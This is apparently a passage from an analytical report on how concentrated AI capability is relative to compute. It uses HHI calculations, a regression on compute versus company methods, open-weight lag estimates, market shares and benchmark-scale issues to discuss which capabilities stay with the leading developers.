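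The scaling law gives two more exponents to try in the formula. If we weight developers by the inverse of avoidable loss, the exponent a is 0.155 and the index is 2,006, so the five are practically equal. But a developer with more chips can also run more copies of its model. If total capability is the number of copies times the quality of each, a is 1.155 and the index is 2,281, slightly above the index for compute. Larger models need more chips per copy, which would lower the exponent. Diminishing returns therefore make the quality of a single answer more even across developers than compute is, but they hardly narrow the gap in how much work each developer can do with all its copies.

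### Scale against company methods

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate the effects of compute from those of better methods. It uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A regression divides the differences in scores among compute, progress shared by the whole field, an effect for each company, and factors specific to each model.

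Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That raises a model from 50 to 69 percent correct, but only from 90 to 95. Company effects explained 14 to 34 percent of the variation, depending on which models were included, and differences specific to individual models explained 32 to 47 percent. Compute was the dominant factor at the frontier. The next table breaks down the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best-scoring model in the first part of the period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. It uses log-odds, the scale on which the regression's effects add up.

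| Source of improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, and probably too high. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, while *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses 3.8 × 10²⁶. With Du's figure and the same regression, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still three times the contribution of shared progress and seven times that of company methods. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most doubtful compute estimates, compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

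Their company effects allow a rough test of whether secret methods add to the leaders' advantage. By these estimates, xAI got about 13 times as much from its compute as small developers did, OpenAI 10 times, Anthropic 9, Google 6 and Meta 5. If we multiply each developer's compute at the end of 2025 by its factor, the HHI among the five rises from 2,219 to about 2,370. The increase is modest partly because xAI, which has the largest factor, has the least compute of the five. The factors for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are also very imprecise, and none of these three companies' effects is statistically distinguishable from zero.

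Better methods made the most difference below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period. Microsoft, which mostly trained small models, had one of the largest company effects, using compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. If a company had a secret method that reliably improved efficiency, its own models would probably differ less.

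The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now score highest on most tests. Epoch AI publishes scores for these models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and some estimates of their training compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
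| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, used about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored slightly higher than it with less than a seventh of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for both of these models as speculative, and their scores are too uncertain to be sure which is better. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong for compute alone to explain these rankings.

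Models trained with little compute may owe part of their success to models trained with much more. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger model, and the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted in the new model's total. To the extent that developers behind the frontier rely on distillation, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability depends on someone else training a frontier model first. Distillation would then let smaller developers stay close to the frontier but not move ahead of it.

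### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly capability spreads beyond the companies with the most compute. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models from January to May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

The method favors open models. For each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the record model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of repeated estimates that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. With central estimates only, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

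How far open models lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has newer figures for particular skills.

| Capability | Lag in months | Source |
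|---|---|---|
| General, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by central estimates) | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |

A lag of half a year is small compared with the gap in compute, so the quality of released models is clearly spread more evenly than compute. The leading open models in these comparisons come from Chinese developers. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad, while OpenAI alone used about 11 percent of the compute then running.

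These comparisons can't include models that no outsider has tested. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low partly because leading developers don't always release their best models. If their internal models were six months ahead of their public ones, a seven-month lag would really be thirteen months, but the six-month figure is an assumption, and there is no published measurement of that gap. As companies hold back more of their strongest models, the measured lag could shrink even though the true lag is growing.

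Downloading a model also doesn't provide the chips to run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. Someone with one such card can run a very good model, but a company with a million H100e can run the same model for millions of people at once, or use thousands of copies on one research problem. Open weights therefore make access to good models more equal, but the number of copies people can run remains as concentrated as the hardware.

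### Falling concentration in the market for models

Sales and usage have become much less concentrated. Du estimates that the HHI for the market in AI model services fell 54 percent, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The effective number of companies rose from 2.2 to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, which alone lowered the index by 3,069 points, while its rivals' growth raised it by about 600. More than half of the decline came in the first year, when the index fell by 1,343 points, compared with only 204 in the last.

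Du says the market has moved from highly to moderately concentrated, but this uses the old American threshold of 2,500. By the current threshold of 1,800, it is still highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculated a much lower index of 1,149 for usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, but that probably understates concentration, so Du's figure is likely to be closer to the level for the whole market.

Neither index measures who can do the hardest work. Suppose nine developers offer models, and 90 percent of usage is for routine tasks that any of them can handle, split equally among the nine. The other 10 percent is for difficult tasks that only two developers' models can do, split equally between those two. The two leaders then have 15 percent of total usage each, and the other seven have 10 percent each. The HHI for total usage is 1,150, almost exactly the OpenRouter figure, but the HHI for the difficult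 tasks alone is 5,000.

The two leaders stand out more when concentration is measured by revenue instead of usage. If difficult work costs 20 times as much per token as routine work, each of the two leaders gets 38 percent of revenue, and the HHI rises to about 2,960.

Judging by prices, the real market seems to be divided in a similar way. Du estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years, but found no steady decline for the most expensive class. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its reasoning model R1. By the next quarter, newer reasoning models again cost about 23 times as much as ordinary ones. A leader can apparently charge a high price for something nobody else offers, but often only for months, and it needs a new advance to do so again.

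A model that its developer keeps internal has no customers and no price, so it adds nothing to a usage or revenue index. If the two leading developers stopped selling their best models and used them only for their own research, their market shares would fall. The index would then show a more competitive market, even though the gap in capability had widened.

### Why benchmark scores have no shares

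Test results can't replace data on chips and customers in calculating an HHI, because the index requires shares of a total and test scores don't add up to a meaningful total. Two models that each answer half the questions correctly may not cover all the questions together, since both may answer the same half.

The result also depends on where the scale begins. GPT-5.5 Pro has an ECI score of 159.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, Meta's Muse Spark 155.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 151.6. If we calculate each model's share of the total, the HHI is 2,001, almost the minimum for five models. But the ECI's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. Subtracting 150 from every score raises the HHI to 2,378, and subtracting 151.6 reduces Kimi K2.6's share to zero.

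Fogelson and colleagues explain that researchers usually choose a measure because it ranks models correctly, without asking whether a ten-point gap means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Two measures of the same models can therefore give very different levels of concentration. For the two later models in the earlier example, the HHI is 5,000 when calculated from single-step success and about 9,800 when calculated from the length of task they can complete.

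It is better to report capability gaps in units that people can interpret, such as the lag in months, the ratio between the lengths of task that two models can finish, or the number of developers whose models pass a fixed test. That number can be converted into an HHI if we treat all the developers who pass as equal. All three measures still depend on the choice of test, but none depends on an arbitrary zero point.

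### Which capabilities stay with the leaders

For routine work, the evidence favours the view that capability will spread. Once a model can summarise a document or answer a customer's question well, a better model adds little. The compute needed for such work falls quickly, and many companies can supply it.

The same process spreads abilities that become dangerous once a model passes a certain level. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, though it was well behind the strongest closed American models. AISI, its British counterpart,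 describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. With a lag of six or seven months, the leaders' advantage is temporary, and everyone else has only that long to prepare.

Contests are different, because success depends on being better than an opponent. A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, but it still loses to a stronger program. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes entirely to the highest-scoring model, so that a tiny lead in quality can completely concentrate the reward. Cyberattack and defence between well-equipped opponents, financial trading and military planning are all somewhat like this, so a small lag on an ordinary benchmark can still be a serious disadvantage in them.

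Long projects also favour the leaders, since small differences in reliability become large differences in how much work a model can finish unaided. AI research is one such project, and the one that could make capability much more concentrated than compute. Direct evidence is still thin. According to Epoch AI, as of October 2026 the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. That shows how much work the researchers give to the models, but not how much faster the company's research is going. If the value to research has grown anywhere near as fast as the use, a developer with an unreleased model could gain a large lead before any outside test detected it.

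A lead in models is also easier to lose than a lead in chips. Stead and Hobbs point out that access to models can change instantly, for example if someone hacks a system or seizes control of it. Moving a million H100e would take months and require a very large building to house them, but a thief could copy the leader's best model, which took years to develop, onto a few disks. The thief would still lack the chips to run many copies of the model or train its successor.
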